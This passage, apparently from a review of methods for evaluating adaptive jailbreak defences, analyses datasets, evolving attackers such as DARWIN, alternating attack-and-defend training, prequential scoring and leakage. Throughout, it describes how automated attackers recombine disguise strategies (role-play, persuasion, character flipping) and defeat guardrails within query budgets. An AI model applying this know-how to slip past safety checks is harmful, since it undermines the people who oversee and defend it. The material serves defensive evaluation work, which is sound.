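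This is a reasonable guess at how exploits spread, but it is based on website votes rather than attacks on a chatbot. The peak-day rule also distorts the timing. An exploit posted in February that became popular in May enters the dataset as new in May, although a careful operator could have trained on it in February. The rule removes the early period when an adaptive defence might collect its first examples, so it may exaggerate how unprepared a detector would have been.

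#### Relabelling and payloads

The JailbreakHub prompts have real dates but, according to Piet and colleagues, unreliable labels. After removing duplicates, they had 2,674 prompts labelled as jailbreaks. They used keyword searches to remove 1,036, mostly long role-play stories that were meant to produce explicit content and can't carry an arbitrary payload. They then searched the rest for phrases typical of universal jailbreaks and confirmed 223 of the 318 matches by hand. They sorted the remaining 1,320 by hand into six categories and kept 715. The 223 and 715 prompts add up to 938, although the paper gives a total of 900. Either way, about two-thirds of the supposed jailbreaks didn't meet the definition.

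Relabelling is especially important when the prompts are ordered by date. If explicit stories had become more common on these sites during 2023, a detector trained to find universal jailbreaks would have missed a larger share of the prompts labelled "jailbreak" each month. The additional misses would have looked like evolving attacks, but they would have been stories the detector was never meant to catch.

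Most of the jailbreaks came without a harmful request, or payload. Piet and colleagues gathered more than 3,900 distinct payloads from other datasets and assigned each one at random to a single jailbreak, so that a detector couldn't succeed by memorising payloads. This removes an obvious source of leakage between months. But the payloads have no dates, so only the jailbreaks change systematically over the year. The dataset therefore can't show what happens when people begin asking for new kinds of harm, as they did with gambling at the bank in the study by Ming and colleagues.

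#### What the fixed detector missed

Piet and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 3 billion parameters to detect jailbreaks, using the first month of data, and then left it unchanged. Over nine months, its false negative rate, the share of jailbreaks it missed, rose from 0.2% to 5.5% at a strict threshold that wrongly flags 0.1% of benign prompts. At a looser threshold that wrongly flags 1%, it missed only 2.5% in the last month. Over half of the jailbreaks missed at the strict threshold that month therefore still scored high enough to be caught at the looser one.

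The direction of the result is credible, since a detector trained on one month of exploits would not be expected to do better on later ones, but the size of the effect is less certain. When Piet and colleagues repeated the training ten times with different random seeds, the fixed detector caught 95.8% of jailbreaks over the whole period, plus or minus 2 points, but the figure for the last month comes from a single run.

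Repeated sampling adds to the uncertainty. The dataset contains about 360 jailbreaks per 28 days, so a miss rate of 5.5% means roughly 20 missed prompts. These could be 20 different exploits, which would indicate broad change, or one popular exploit that the simulation happened to draw 20 times. An evaluator can tell these cases apart by counting distinct missed exploits as well as missed prompts. The margin of error should be calculated by resampling whole exploits, since copies of the same exploit tend to succeed or fail together.

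Because exploits repeat, at most 76 of the 3,000 prompts made from JailbreakChat exploits (2.5%) can be an exploit's first appearance. The rest combine an exploit that has already appeared with a new payload. A defence that missed every exploit the first time and caught every repeat would still score 97.5% on this part of the dataset. This part fairly represents the attacks an operator faces if most attackers copy popular prompts, but it mainly tests whether a defence recognises exploits it has already seen. To support a claim about new attacks, the evaluator should score first appearances separately.

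Piet and colleagues also tested their approach on a sudden change. They generated 1,200 prompts with GCG and 1,600 with AutoDAN, two automated attacks that don't appear in the dataset. Their regularly retrained detector, which did very well on the dated stream, caught 12% of the GCG prompts and 9% of the AutoDAN ones. The dated sequence of 2023 contains gradual change in human-written prompts, so success on it is weak evidence that a detector can handle an abrupt change of technique.

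#### How rare are real jailbreaks?

About one in six prompts in the combined dataset is a jailbreak, but its WildChat portion suggests a far lower rate in ordinary use. Piet and colleagues searched these supposedly benign WildChat logs for jailbreaks by running every prompt through a model called Mistral and examining by hand the 1,200 that produced toxic answers. They found 54 jailbreaks among about 19,700 prompts, or 0.27%. The true rate may be higher, because this search could not find jailbreaks that failed against Mistral, but it would have to be about 60 times as high to match the rate in the combined dataset.

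As with AdaptiveGuard, false alarms cause a larger share of a defence's updates when attacks are rarer. If a detector caught every jailbreak and wrongly flagged 1% of benign prompts, false alarms would make up 5% of what it flagged on the dataset, but 79% at the WildChat rate. An evaluator who can't run a stream with a realistic proportion of attacks can at least run two streams with different proportions and check whether the defence learns equally well from both.

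#### Using the dates as a control

A dated sequence has only one order, but evaluators can still test how much the dates matter. They can shuffle the jailbreaks across the year and rerun the same fixed detector. If its misses no longer rise, the original rise came from the order of the jailbreaks. They can also start the detector in February, March, April and so on, to see whether its performance always declines at about the same rate or whether one unusual month accounts for most of the loss.

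### Recombined techniques

Many attacks are only partly new, because attackers can build them from existing parts. Counting first appearances misses this because it treats each exploit as either old or new. The attacker in *DARWIN* is a program that begins with 50 strategies for disguising a harmful request and expands its collection to 200. It finds some by searching public sources and creates others by crossing and mutating those it already has. A candidate enters the collection only if it differs enough in meaning from the existing strategies and succeeds at least 80% of the time against a small test model. During an attack, the program can apply up to three strategies in succession, which gives about 200³, or 8 million, possible sequences.

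The recombined strategies contributed much to its success. Against Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from early 2026, the full program succeeded on 78.2% of harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark. That rate fell to 56.5% without crossing and mutation, and to 52% without the search for outside strategies. Recombining old techniques can therefore produce effective new attacks, although these results don't measure how often human attackers work this way.

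The evaluator can record the components of each attack and whether the defence has already seen them, because a yes-or-no label for "new technique" is too imprecise. A new combination of role-play and Base64 tests something different if the defence has already seen attacks using each separately than if it has seen neither. A defence that has seen both may block the combination only because it recognises one of the parts. That protection is useful, but it isn't evidence that the defence can handle an unfamiliar technique.

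### Attacks made against the current defence

In the sequences described so far, the evaluator can write down every prompt before the experiment begins. A real attacker whose prompt fails will change it and try again. The next prompt then depends on the defence:

x_t = A(g_t, H_(t−1))

Here g_t is the harmful goal, A is the attacker's method, and H_(t−1) is the record of earlier attempts and responses. Since the responses depend on the defence state, two defences that face the same attacker will soon receive different prompts.

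Such an experiment has two learners, the attacker and the defence, and the main design choice is which of them may learn during scoring. DARWIN, Lifelong Safety Alignment and Self-Evolving Defense each make a different choice.

#### The attacker learns and the defence stands still

In DARWIN's final tests, the defence is fixed and only the attacker adapts. For each harmful request, the attacker may query the target up to 60 times and stops at the first success. It learns which strategies tend to work in succession against this target and uses what it has learned on later requests. Every attack program in the comparison receives the requests in the same order. Qi and colleagues reset the attacker's memory whenever the target or the dataset changes.

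Resetting the attacker between targets serves the same purpose as a starting checkpoint for the defence. Without the reset, the attacker would already have practised on the first target when it reached the second, which might look weaker only because it was tested later. The fixed order of requests is fair to the competing attackers, but it creates an order effect within each run, because the attacker has more experience by the last request than it had at the first. Repeating the run with the requests in other orders would show how large this effect is.

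The budget of 60 queries also changes what the attack success rate means, because a request counts as a success if any attempt gets through. If each attempt had an independent chance p of success, then

ASR = 1 − (1 − p)⁶⁰.

The ASR would be 45% with p = 1% and 95% with p = 5%. A guardrail that catches 95% of individual jailbreak prompts could therefore fail on 95% of the harmful goals. Real attempts are not independent, since the attacker learns from its failures and some goals are harder than others, but the calculation shows why an ASR means little without the number of attempts.

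Qwen3Guard, a public guardrail, labelled 98.2% of the plain HarmBench requests unsafe, but DARWIN's attacker got disguised versions of 99.7% of them past it, after an average of 2.7 queries. Qi and colleagues counted an attempt as successful only if a separate judge model classified the disguised prompt as still being a request for the same harmful thing. Without that condition, the attacker could have been credited with a success for gradually turning the request into a harmless one.

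#### The attacker and the defence take turns

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, train the attacker and the defence alternately. The defence in this case is the protected model itself. One iteration has these steps:

1. The attacker, a language model that has received strategies extracted from ten research papers, tries to obtain answers to about 4,000 harmful requests from the frozen defender.
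2. It analyses its failures and proposes new attempts. The experimenters also retrain it on its successes.
3. The attack phase stops when the attacker has succeeded on 95% of the requests or has gone through five rounds.
4. The experimenters train the defender on the successful attacks paired with refusals, together with ordinary helpful conversations. They always start this training from the original defender, which is meant to limit forgetting.

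They ran two iterations and tested each pairing on 100 requests that neither side had trained on, with eight attempts per request.

The defence changes which attacks appear in the next wave. In the first iteration, fictional scenarios and role-play made up about 25% of successful strategies, more than any other kind. After the defender's first update, their share fell below 5%, and technical language and indirect questions replaced them. This order depended on what the defender had just learned rather than on an evaluator's choice, so a different defender would have produced a different order.

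#### Both learn during the test

In the main tests of Self-Evolving Defense, the attacker and the defence both learn during the scored run. The defence starts each benchmark with an empty memory. Before the agent acts, the defence retrieves relevant policies and adds them to the agent's instructions. After the agent finishes, a judge reads the full record, and if the judge finds harm, the defence writes or revises policies. These changes can protect only later episodes. Two published attack programs, AutoDAN-Turbo and X-Teaming, use the agent's responses to refine their prompts, within a fixed query limit for each harmful goal.

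This is the closest of the three to deployment, but the score depends on the length of the stream. In one run of 100 goals, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 98 against the undefended agent and on 10 against the defended one, with the early successes coming while the memory was still empty. If the first 6 attacks on such a defence succeed and 4% of later attacks do, the overall ASR is 9.8% for a stream of 100 goals and 4.6% for a stream of 1,000, even though the defence works equally well in both cases. Reporting the ASR separately for successive parts of the stream avoids this problem.

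Le and colleagues froze the defence's memory after 100 goals while X-Teaming continued. The cumulative ASR was 23.4% with no defence, 13.4% with the frozen memory and 9.4% with a memory that kept growing. Most of the benefit therefore came from what the defence learned in the first 100 goals. The 4-point gap probably understates the value of continued learning, because the cumulative rate includes those first 100 goals, before the two versions diverged.

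The complete comparison has four runs, one for each combination of a learning or frozen attacker with a learning or frozen defence. If the only run is the one where both learn, a flat attack success rate could mean that neither side is improving or that both are improving equally fast.

### Replayed attacks and live attackers

Saving the successful prompts from one test and replaying them against an updated defence is less expensive than running a live attacker again, but it can greatly overstate the protection. Suppose an attacker that wants to find the birthday cake has ten disguises, six of which work. It tries them in a fixed order and stops at the first success, so the evaluator records only that disguise, a scene from a novel. If the updated defence blocks that scene, replaying the saved prompts gives an ASR of 0%. A live attacker would move on to the next disguise that works, and its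 ASR would still be 100% after a few more queries.

The experiment on Lifelong Safety Alignment allows a small comparison of this kind.

| Attacker trained against | Defender tested | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Original defender | Original defender | 73% |
| Original defender | After first update | 4% |
| Defender after first update | After first update | 9% |
| Defender after first update | After second update | 7% |

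Here the old attacker writes new prompts rather than replaying saved ones, but it hasn't adapted to the new defender. It succeeded on 4 of the 100 requests against the defender's first update, and on 9 after the experimenters retrained it on that defender. An increase is expected, but a difference of 5 requests in 100 is too small to show how much testing with an outdated attacker overstates a defence's robustness in general.

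The last row is more important, because Wang and colleagues present the 7% as the defender's final result. No attacker had trained against the defender after its second update, so the 7% is comparable to the 4% above it, not to the 9%. Any experiment that ends with a defence update has this problem. The simplest fix is to end with an attack phase and report its ASR.

Results with other attackers suggest that the gap can be large. After the defender's first update, the six known attacks it had trained against had an average ASR of 0.2%. A separate adaptive attack, run with its own code, succeeded 96% of the time after that update and 38% after the second. Qi and colleagues later tested this project's released defender with DARWIN's attacker, which succeeded on 92% of requests after an average of about 21 queries. The 92% and 7% are not directly comparable because the requests, judges and budgets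 differ, but the 7% describes how well the defender resists one particular attacker.

Replays are also biased because language models often give different answers to the same prompt. Suppose the evaluator saves only prompts that succeeded, and each one works 60% of the time. The ASR on the saved prompts starts at 100%, but it will fall to about 60% when the evaluator sends them again, even if the defence has not changed. The evaluator should therefore replay the prompts to the old version as well and compare the two results.

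The same confusion between old attacks and live ones affects evaluations of static defences. Le and colleagues tested defences on HarmBench with adversarial prompts that other researchers had prepared in advance, and also with the two adaptive attacks. The table shows the proportion of successful attacks on the undefended agent that each defence eliminated, calculated from their results.

| Defence | Prepared prompts | X-Teaming | AutoDAN-Turbo |
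|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 68% | 20% | 0.1% |
| SafeHarbor, which retrieves safety rules from a memory | 62% | 30% | 5% |
| Self-Evolving Defense | 88% | 84% | 82% |

Testing Llama Guard only on the prepared prompts would suggest that it removed two-thirds of the danger. But the adaptive programs are also stronger attacks in general. AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded 98% of the time against the undefended agent, compared with 26% for the prepared prompts, so the table can't show how much of the difference comes from adapting to each defence. To measure the effect of adaptation, an evaluator could run AutoDAN-Turbo against the undefended agent, replay its prompts to each defence, and then let it attack each defence directly. Le and colleagues cite Nasr and colleagues' *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) for the broader point that attackers who can adapt to a defence often defeat it.

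### Comparing defences that faced different prompts

Live attacks test a single defence more realistically, but they make it harder to compare two defences. If an attacker succeeds on 20% of goals against one defence and 30% against another, the first may be stronger, or the attacker may have been unlucky when searching for attacks against it. The attack may also suit one design better. A program that learns from detailed refusals will struggle against a guardrail that returns only "blocked", even if another attacker would find many weaknesses in it.

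Comparisons between defences are also noisier when the prompts differ. With 100 goals per defence, the difference between attack success rates of 20% and 30% has a standard error of about 6 points if the results are independent. When both defences receive identical prompts, they tend to succeed and fail on the same ones, which makes the estimated difference more precise. Live attacks lose much of this precision because they send different prompts to each defence, so the evaluator needs more goals or several runs with different random seeds.

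It helps to keep everything about the attacker the same except its responses to the defence: its initial knowledge, its budget, the goals and their order, and the point at which its memory is reset. In one useful design, Qi and colleagues saved the attacker and the guardrail at seven stages of training, when the attacker had between 50 and 200 strategies, and then ran every saved attacker against every saved guardrail, for 49 combinations. The attacker with 150 strategies, for instance, succeeded on 84% of requests against the guardrail from the 50-strategy stage. When one side is held constant, any change in ASR reflects the other side's progress.

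The other design tests every defence on the same fixed set of attacks. Qi and colleagues took 30 strategies from attack families they had kept out of all training, applied them to 100 harmful requests, and used the resulting prompts against every guardrail. The ASR was 54% against the guardrail from the 50-strategy stage and 26% against the final one. A guardrail that trained with an attacker limited to its first 50 strategies ended at 49%, and one whose attacker kept evolving but received no feedback from the guardrail ended at 38%. Because the prompts were identical, these differences are attributable to the guardrails and their training, which makes a fixed set better than live attacks for ranking guardrails. But the prompts were not adapted to the guardrail being tested, so 26% probably underestimates the ASR a determined attacker would achieve. Live attacks give a better estimate of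 how often each guardrail would fail.

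## Predicting before updating

An adaptive defence learns from the same prompts that test it, however the evaluator builds the sequence of attacks. Predict-then-update separates the two uses by letting the defence learn from a prompt only after classifying it. Statisticians call this prequential evaluation, short for "predictive sequential". Philip Dawid introduced the term in 1984, when he proposed judging a statistical model by making it forecast each observation from the earlier ones and comparing the forecasts with what happened. People judge weather forecasters in much the same way. A forecast for Tuesday counts only if it came out before Tuesday, but Tuesday's weather may inform Wednesday's forecast.

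Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues (2013), in *On evaluating stream learning algorithms*, built a general framework around predicting before updating, for testing models that learn from a stream of data. Haug, Tramountani and Kasneci (2022), in *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams*, reported that this was the most common evaluation strategy in the field by 2022. They also found that published results depend heavily on the details of the evaluation. Five papers had tested the same standard algorithm on the Covertype dataset and reported accuracies from 66.8% to 80.3%.

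The main alternative is a periodic hold-out test, in which the evaluator pauses the stream at intervals and scores the defence's current state on separate prompts. AdaptiveGuard's DSR curves come from such tests, although the guardrail also classifies each update prompt before training on it. A hold-out test measures a single state more cleanly, but Haug and colleagues point out that it can miss a short-lived change between tests. A prequential test scores the defence on every prompt, and the evaluator doesn't have to set any aside.

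### The algorithm

In the notation used so far, a prequential test of an adaptive defence has these steps:

1. Load the starting checkpoint S_1 and set t = 1.
2. Give the defence the prompt x_t without its label.
3. Record the prediction f(x_t; S_t). The defence can't revise it later.
4. Compare the prediction with the true label y_t and record the loss ℓ_t, which is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise.
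5. Let the defence update: S_(t+1) = U(S_t, x_t, feedback).
6. Increase t by 1 and return to step 2 until the stream ends.

Step 3 must leave the state unchanged, which is easy to get wrong in a defence with a memory. If the system stores every prompt on arrival and then searches its memory for similar entries, the closest match will be the prompt itself. Storing the prompt is already part of the update, even if the program appears to predict first.

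An evaluator can test for such errors by changing one prompt's label and rerunning the stream with all randomness fixed. Every prediction up to and including the one for that prompt should stay the same. If any of them changes, the label is leaking into predictions that should have been made without it.

### Averaging the errors

The simplest summary of a prequential run is the cumulative error, the average loss so far:

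E_t = (ℓ_1 + ℓ_2 + … + ℓ_t) / t

This includes all the errors that the defence made before it had learned anything, so it is usually more pessimistic than a hold-out test of the final state. Gama and colleagues therefore recommend giving old errors less influence. One way is a sliding window, which averages only the last w losses:

E_t(w) = (ℓ_(t−w+1) + … + ℓ_t) / w

The other is a fading factor α between 0 and 1, which shrinks the weight of every old loss a little at each step. ADLStream's *PrequentialEvaluator*, part of a software library for learning from streams, computes it from two running totals that both start at zero:

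A_t = ℓ_t + α × A_(t−1)

N_t = 1 + α × N_(t−1)

E_t(α) = A_t / N_t

With α = 0.95, a loss from 20 steps ago has 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of the weight of the latest one. N_t approaches 1 / (1 − α) = 20, so the result behaves roughly like a window of 20 prompts. The fading factor is faster to compute than a window, and Gama and colleagues note that it doesn't require storing old losses.

Suppose that a defence misses the first 20 attacks of a new kind and catches every later one. The three formulas then give different error rates:

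| Attacks so far | Cumulative | Window of 20 | Fading factor of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 40 | 50% | 0% | 26% |
| 100 | 20% | 0% | 1% |

An operator needs the cumulative figure to know how many attacks got through, or one of the others to know how well the defence works now. Publishing only the last row of the window column would hide the 20 missed attacks.

In a mixed stream, the evaluator should keep separate averages for attacks and benign prompts. If one prompt in 100 is a jailbreak, a defence that never blocks anything has a combined error of only 1%. A window of 100 prompts would also contain only one attack on average, so it is better to define the ASR window as the last 100 attacks.

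### One prompt at a time or in batches

Many defences don't update after every prompt. *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning* (Hammoud, Prabhu et al., 2023) describes the usual procedure for deep neural networks: score the model on the next batch of examples, add the result to the running average, and only then train on that batch. This follows the same rule of predicting before updating, but with a batch instead of a single prompt.

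The batch size can still change the score a lot. Suppose a defence recognises a template after one example, and it faces 20 attacks that share a template. It catches 19 of them if it updates after every prompt, but none if it updates after every batch of 20, because it then classifies the whole batch before learning from any of it. Neither result involves leakage, but they describe different deployments. Two defences are comparable only if they update on the same schedule, or if each uses the schedule its operator would use.

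Leakage occurs when the defence learns from prompts it hasn't yet classified. Suppose the test program classifies a batch of 20 prompts in groups of five and triggers an update after the first group. If the update receives only those five prompts, nothing leaks, and the experiment simply has batches of five. But if the program passes the whole batch to the update, the defence classifies the last 15 prompts after learning from them. A defence that could only recognise exact copies of stored prompts would miss the first five and catch the other 15, scoring 75% when the correct score is 0%.

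Running prompts in parallel can cause the same error even when the algorithm itself is correct. In the memory that Choi and colleagues designed, a new entry can be retrieved as soon as the system writes it. Suppose an evaluator sends 20 prompts to such a defence at once, and the connection drops before the answer to the seventh arrives. If the program resends that prompt, the memory may already contain an entry written from it. The remedy is to classify the whole batch against a fixed copy of the state and log the state's version beside each prediction.

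### Checking the order in a rule-writing defence

The defence by Hu and Hooi, which writes a rule after each successful attack, correctly predicts before it updates. Their algorithm classifies the prompt, retrieves matching rules and generates an answer. A judge inside the system then examines the answer and triggers a new rule if the answer was harmful. The algorithm returns the original answer, not one regenerated under the new rule, so attacks that succeed while the rule book is still empty count against the defence.

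Some of their results are hard to reconcile with this description. DeepInception, an attack that nests a harmful request in layers of fiction, succeeded 25.7% of the time against an undefended Gemini-3-Flash-Preview and 0.1% against the defended one. The requests come from AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful prompts. If the stream contained all 520, a single success would give an ASR of 0.2%, which is already above the reported figure. Hu and Hooi also plot this run in batches of 20 and say that ASR fell to nearly zero after the first batch. If the new rules took effect only in the next batch, about five attacks in the first batch should have succeeded, for an overall ASR of about 1%.

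This isn't evidence of leakage. The 0.1% could be an average over several runs. A run might also contain no counted success if the judge that triggers new rules found an answer harmful and the judge that scores the attacks, which is a different model, did not. A log of each prediction, with the number of rules in memory at the time, would settle the question.

### Membrane's zero-day streams

The PAP stream on AgentHarm described earlier is one of 12 on which Choi and colleagues tested Membrane, one for each of six attacks on two benchmarks. They call these zero-day streams because the memory contains no example of the attack when the stream begins. For each stream they did the following:

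1. They withheld one attack and filled the memory from the other five. This warm-up used 28 harmful requests and 28 benign ones for HarmBench, and 8 of each for AgentHarm.
2. They kept a copy of this memory with updating switched off, as a frozen control.
3. They applied the withheld attack to new harmful requests and mixed these with benign requests in random order. A HarmBench stream had 320 of each, and an AgentHarm stream had 176 of each. No request appeared twice.
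4. The guard judged each request under the current memory before the system could learn from it. The feedback came from a separate reviewer model.
5. They repeated the stream in 15 random orders for HarmBench and 8 for AgentHarm, and pooled the results from the final part of each run.

Each cell in the table gives the score with the frozen memory, then the score near the end of the stream. F1 here is a combined score for blocking attacks and admitting benign requests. All figures are percentages.

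| Withheld attack | HarmBench ASR | HarmBench FRR | HarmBench F1 | AgentHarm ASR | AgentHarm FRR | AgentHarm F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 17.2 → 16.4 | 5.0 → 5.1 | 88.5 → 88.9 | 42.0 → 23.2 | 4.0 → 10.7 | 72.3 → 82.6 |
| PAP | 46.6 → 27.0 | 2.5 → 5.4 | 69.0 → 82.4 | 73.9 → 34.5 | 5.1 → 17.0 | 41.0 → 73.2 |
| TAP | 15.9 → 8.0 | 2.8 → 4.5 | 90.1 → 93.7 | 27.8 → 14.3 | 9.1 → 15.1 | 80.5 → 85.3 |
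| ReNeLLM | 13.4 → 3.2 | 2.8 → 3.6 | 91.6 → 96.6 | 31.2 → 1.8 | 7.4 → 13.0 | 78.9 → 92.3 |
| FlipAttack | 15.0 → 0.7 | 5.0 → 4.8 | 89.7 → 97.2 | 33.0 → 6.5 | 8.0 → 17.6 | 77.6 → 87.6 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 32.8 → 20.7 | 2.5 → 3.8 | 79.6 → 86.9 | 53.4 → 39.9 | 4.5 → 9.4 | 62.6 → 72.3 |

F1 rose by more than the margin of error on 11 of the 12 streams. The largest gains, 13.4 points on HarmBench and 32.2 on AgentHarm, were against PAP, the persuasion attack that the frozen memory handled worst. The exception was PAIR on HarmBench, where there was little room for improvement, since even a larger memory filled from all six attacks reached an F1 of only 89.5%.

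The margin of error is probably too narrow. Choi and colleagues use a Wilson interval, a standard margin for proportions, on results pooled over all the orders. But each order contains the same prompts, so 15 orders don't provide 15 times as much independent evidence. Elsewhere in the paper, they decline to pool results from different random seeds for the same reason. Counting each prompt only once would give a margin of roughly 2 points for the smallest of the 11 gains on HarmBench (3.6 points) and 4 points for the smallest on AgentHarm (4.8 points), so the gains would probably still exceed the margin of error.

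The improvement came with a higher FRR on 11 of the 12 streams. In the PAP stream on AgentHarm, the guard blocked 39 more attacks in every 100 but also refused 12 more benign tasks in every 100. That trade-off is good when half the prompts are attacks, as in this stream, but poor for most operators. If only 100 of 10,000 tasks were attacks, the same changes would block about 39 more attacks and refuse nearly 1,200 more benign tasks.

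#### Is it leakage?

Choi and colleagues argue that this is not leakage, and their argument needs both of its premises. Judging each prompt before learning from it prevents the guard from training on that prompt before being tested on it, and the absence of repeated behaviours prevents it from passing later tests by remembering earlier payloads.

Membrane learns from pairs, so the guard must judge both a harmful prompt and its benign twin before the memory learns from either. Otherwise, a twin that arrived later in the stream would be judged using a memory that already described it. Choi and colleagues say that no query is scored by a memory that has seen it, which rules this out, but anyone who reuses their protocol with a random order could easily make this mistake.

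A subtler problem is that they withheld each attack from the memory but not from the design of the system. Every entry in the memory belongs to one of eight named strategies or to a category for anything else. One of the eight, "persuasion", describes PAP. Another, "content transformation", includes character flipping as an example, which is how FlipAttack works. Someone who designed the categories before PAP or FlipAttack existed might have drawn them differently. The frozen control has the same categories, so they don't explain the gains from updating on their own, though they may make the new examples easier to use. But both the frozen scores and the speed of learning may be better than they would be against a truly unfamiliar attack. Removing the relevant category before each stream would test this.

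### A defence that only memorises templates

Even a perfectly ordered test can give a high score to a defence that has learned very little. Suppose a stream has ten waves of ten jailbreaks. Each wave uses one template that no later wave reuses, and every prompt has a different payload. The defence stores each attack's template after classifying it, and blocks a prompt only if its template is already stored.

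| Prompts | Number | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| First prompt of each wave | 10 | 0% |
| Later prompts of each wave | 90 | 100% |
| Whole stream | 100 | 90% |

The defence never learns from a prompt before classifying it, so its 90% score is free of the leakage that predict-then-update prevents. But the defence cannot recognise a new template, and the overall score does not show this.

The 90% depends almost entirely on the length of the waves. If each wave has m prompts, this defence scores 1 − 1/m, which is 50% for waves of two and 99% for waves of 100. An evaluator could therefore get almost any score from the same defence by changing the wave length. Reporting the score separately for each position in the wave avoids this, because the score on the first prompt measures how well the defence recognises a new template, and the scores on later prompts show how quickly it learns that template.

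This defence retains every template it has seen and misses only the first use of each, so shuffling the stream wouldn't expose it. A cruder defence that retains only the most recent template also scores 90% when the waves are intact, but shuffling lowers its score to about 9% because consecutive prompts then seldom share a template.

First prompts are informative, but there are few of them. If a defence catches five of the ten, the 95% Wilson interval for its true catch rate runs from about 24% to 76%. Adding prompts to each wave doesn't narrow this interval, so a precise estimate for new templates requires more templates.

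### Correlated streams and the near-future test

The template example is a case of correlation, in which neighbouring items in a stream resemble each other more than distant ones do. Hammoud and colleagues showed how badly this can distort a prequential score, using streams of photographs ordered by timestamp. In one stream, the task was to identify which of 10,788 landmarks each photograph showed. A "blind" classifier that ignored the photograph and repeated the correct answer for the previous one was right 50% of the time, compared with 0.01% for random guessing. This is presumably because people often upload several pictures of the same place together.

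They then built a real image classifier that exploited the same pattern by training only on the most recent images. It reached an online accuracy of 82% on the landmark stream, more than 30 points above the best published method they compared it with. But its final state scored 5% on images from the whole stream, because it had adapted to the latest batch and forgotten nearly everything else.

Their proposed remedy is to test each state on examples slightly further ahead. In the notation used here, a normal prequential test scores f(x_t; S_t), while a near-future test with a gap of d scores

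f(x_t; S_(t−d)).

The evaluator can run this test by keeping old copies of the state, or by delaying each update until d more prompts have passed. In the example with ten waves, the template memoriser's score falls from 90% with no gap to 50% with a gap of 4. With a gap of 9 it falls to 0%, because the latest prompt it has learned from always belongs to an earlier wave.

The gap shouldn't be larger than necessary, because the stream may change during it for legitimate reasons. Hammoud and colleagues choose the smallest gap at which the blind classifier does no better than random guessing. This was 256 images for the landmarks and 16,384 for a stream of photographs to be matched to locations. With the 256-image gap, the classifier that trained only on recent landmark images did much worse than versions that trained on random samples of everything seen so far, although it had ranked above them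 on online accuracy.

The blind classifier needs adapting for jailbreaks because it can miss correlation between attacks. In the streams by Choi and colleagues, half the prompts are harmful and the order is random, so repeating the last label would be right about half the time at any gap, even though every attack in a stream uses the same technique. A better check is a simple program that compares the wording of each prompt with recent attacks and ignores its meaning. If it scores nearly as well as the defence, the defence may have learned only surface patterns. When a whole stream uses one technique, no gap can separate the test prompts from that technique, so the frozen control provides the only score for an unseen technique.

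Some correlation between attacks belongs in the test, because real attackers also reuse templates. The normal prequential score measures protection against such reuse if the stream repeats its attacks about as often as real traffic does. The near-future score is better evidence of learning that will last.

### When the correlation is the test

The sole purpose of some defences is to resist a run of nearly identical prompts. The PAIR attack can produce such a run by rewriting a refused request and trying again up to 20 times. *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin, 2025) presents a defence that learns during this process, so that refusing one version makes the next less likely to succeed.

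The defence is a small language model that rewrites every incoming prompt before the protected model reads it. It is first trained to word prompts so that the protected model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones well. During the test, whenever the protected model refuses a prompt, the system treats that prompt as harmful and uses it to strengthen the refusal. The defence updates after every five prompts and also retrains on some of its original examples to limit forgetting.

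The similarity of the rewrites makes this kind of learning risky, because many updates in the same direction could fit the defence too closely to a single request. The system therefore tracks the average direction v of its past updates. It splits each new update g into a part parallel to v and a part at right angles to it, then shrinks the parallel part:

g′ = λ × g_parallel + g_perpendicular

Kaneko and colleagues used λ = 0.01, which changes an update of 3 units along the old direction and 4 units across it to 0.03 along and 4 across. Removing this step raised the ASR against Llama 3 by 10.9 points, more than removing any other component they tested.

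The control was the same rewriting model with online learning switched off. In both cases, the attacks ran against the defended system, and the defence's earlier training had excluded the attack under test. These are the ASRs against Llama-3-70B-Instruct, with Llama Guard as the judge:

| Attack | No defence | Defence without online learning | Defence with online learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-GCG | 92% | 56% | 30% |
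| AutoDAN | 91% | 51% | 33% |
| PAIR | 98% | 61% | 31% |
| TAP | 91% | 45% | 32% |
| LLMStinger | 99% | 62% | 36% |

Spacing out the rewrites to remove their correlation would be wrong here, because the claim is about an attacker who sends them one after another. Learning from the third version before classifying the fourth isn't leakage, since a deployed defence could do the same.

The comparison can't show how much the defence learns within each attack, because Kaneko and colleagues kept updating the same model through the entire evaluation set. By the hundredth request, it had learned from the rewrites of the previous 99, so part of the improvement may come from recognising the style of the attack program. Their results suggest that learning from earlier requests matters, because online learning also reduced the success of DAN and ArtPrompt. Those two attacks don't work by successive rewriting,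 so the defence must have carried something over from earlier prompts.

A third run would separate the two effects. The evaluator would leave online learning on but restore the starting checkpoint before each new harmful request. Any improvement over the control would then come from rewrites of that request, and any further improvement in the run without resets would come from earlier requests. The evaluator should calculate each run's margin of error from the number of requests, because 20 rewrites of one request are a single attack, not independent tests.

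## Choosing what to hold out

A defence that predicts before updating can still learn from a very similar earlier prompt, as the template memoriser showed. To prevent this, evaluators should choose what to hold out based on the claim they are testing. In *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings*, Hornung, Nalenz and colleagues (2023) give the rule that test data should reflect the new cases the model will meet. They warn that random splits can give over-optimistic results when data come in clusters, such as several people from one household. A jailbreak can belong to several clusters at once, because it may share its payload with some prompts and its wording with others.

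An evaluator can hold out at least seven different things.

| Held out | Claim that the split supports | Leak that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text | The defence does more than match stored copies | The same prompt with a few words changed |
| Payload | It catches new requests in familiar disguises | The template and technique, and the same request in other words |
| Template | It recognises a technique without its usual wording | Other features of the technique, and payloads |
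| Variant | It withstands changes to a known technique | Whatever the variants have in common |
| Technique | It blocks a disguise it hasn't seen | Payloads, and components shared with other techniques |
| Date | It would have worked on later traffic | Old attacks that people reuse, and later knowledge in the tools that build the defence |
| Benign source | It admits harmless prompts from unfamiliar users or settings | Differences in length or format between all the attacks and all the benign prompts |

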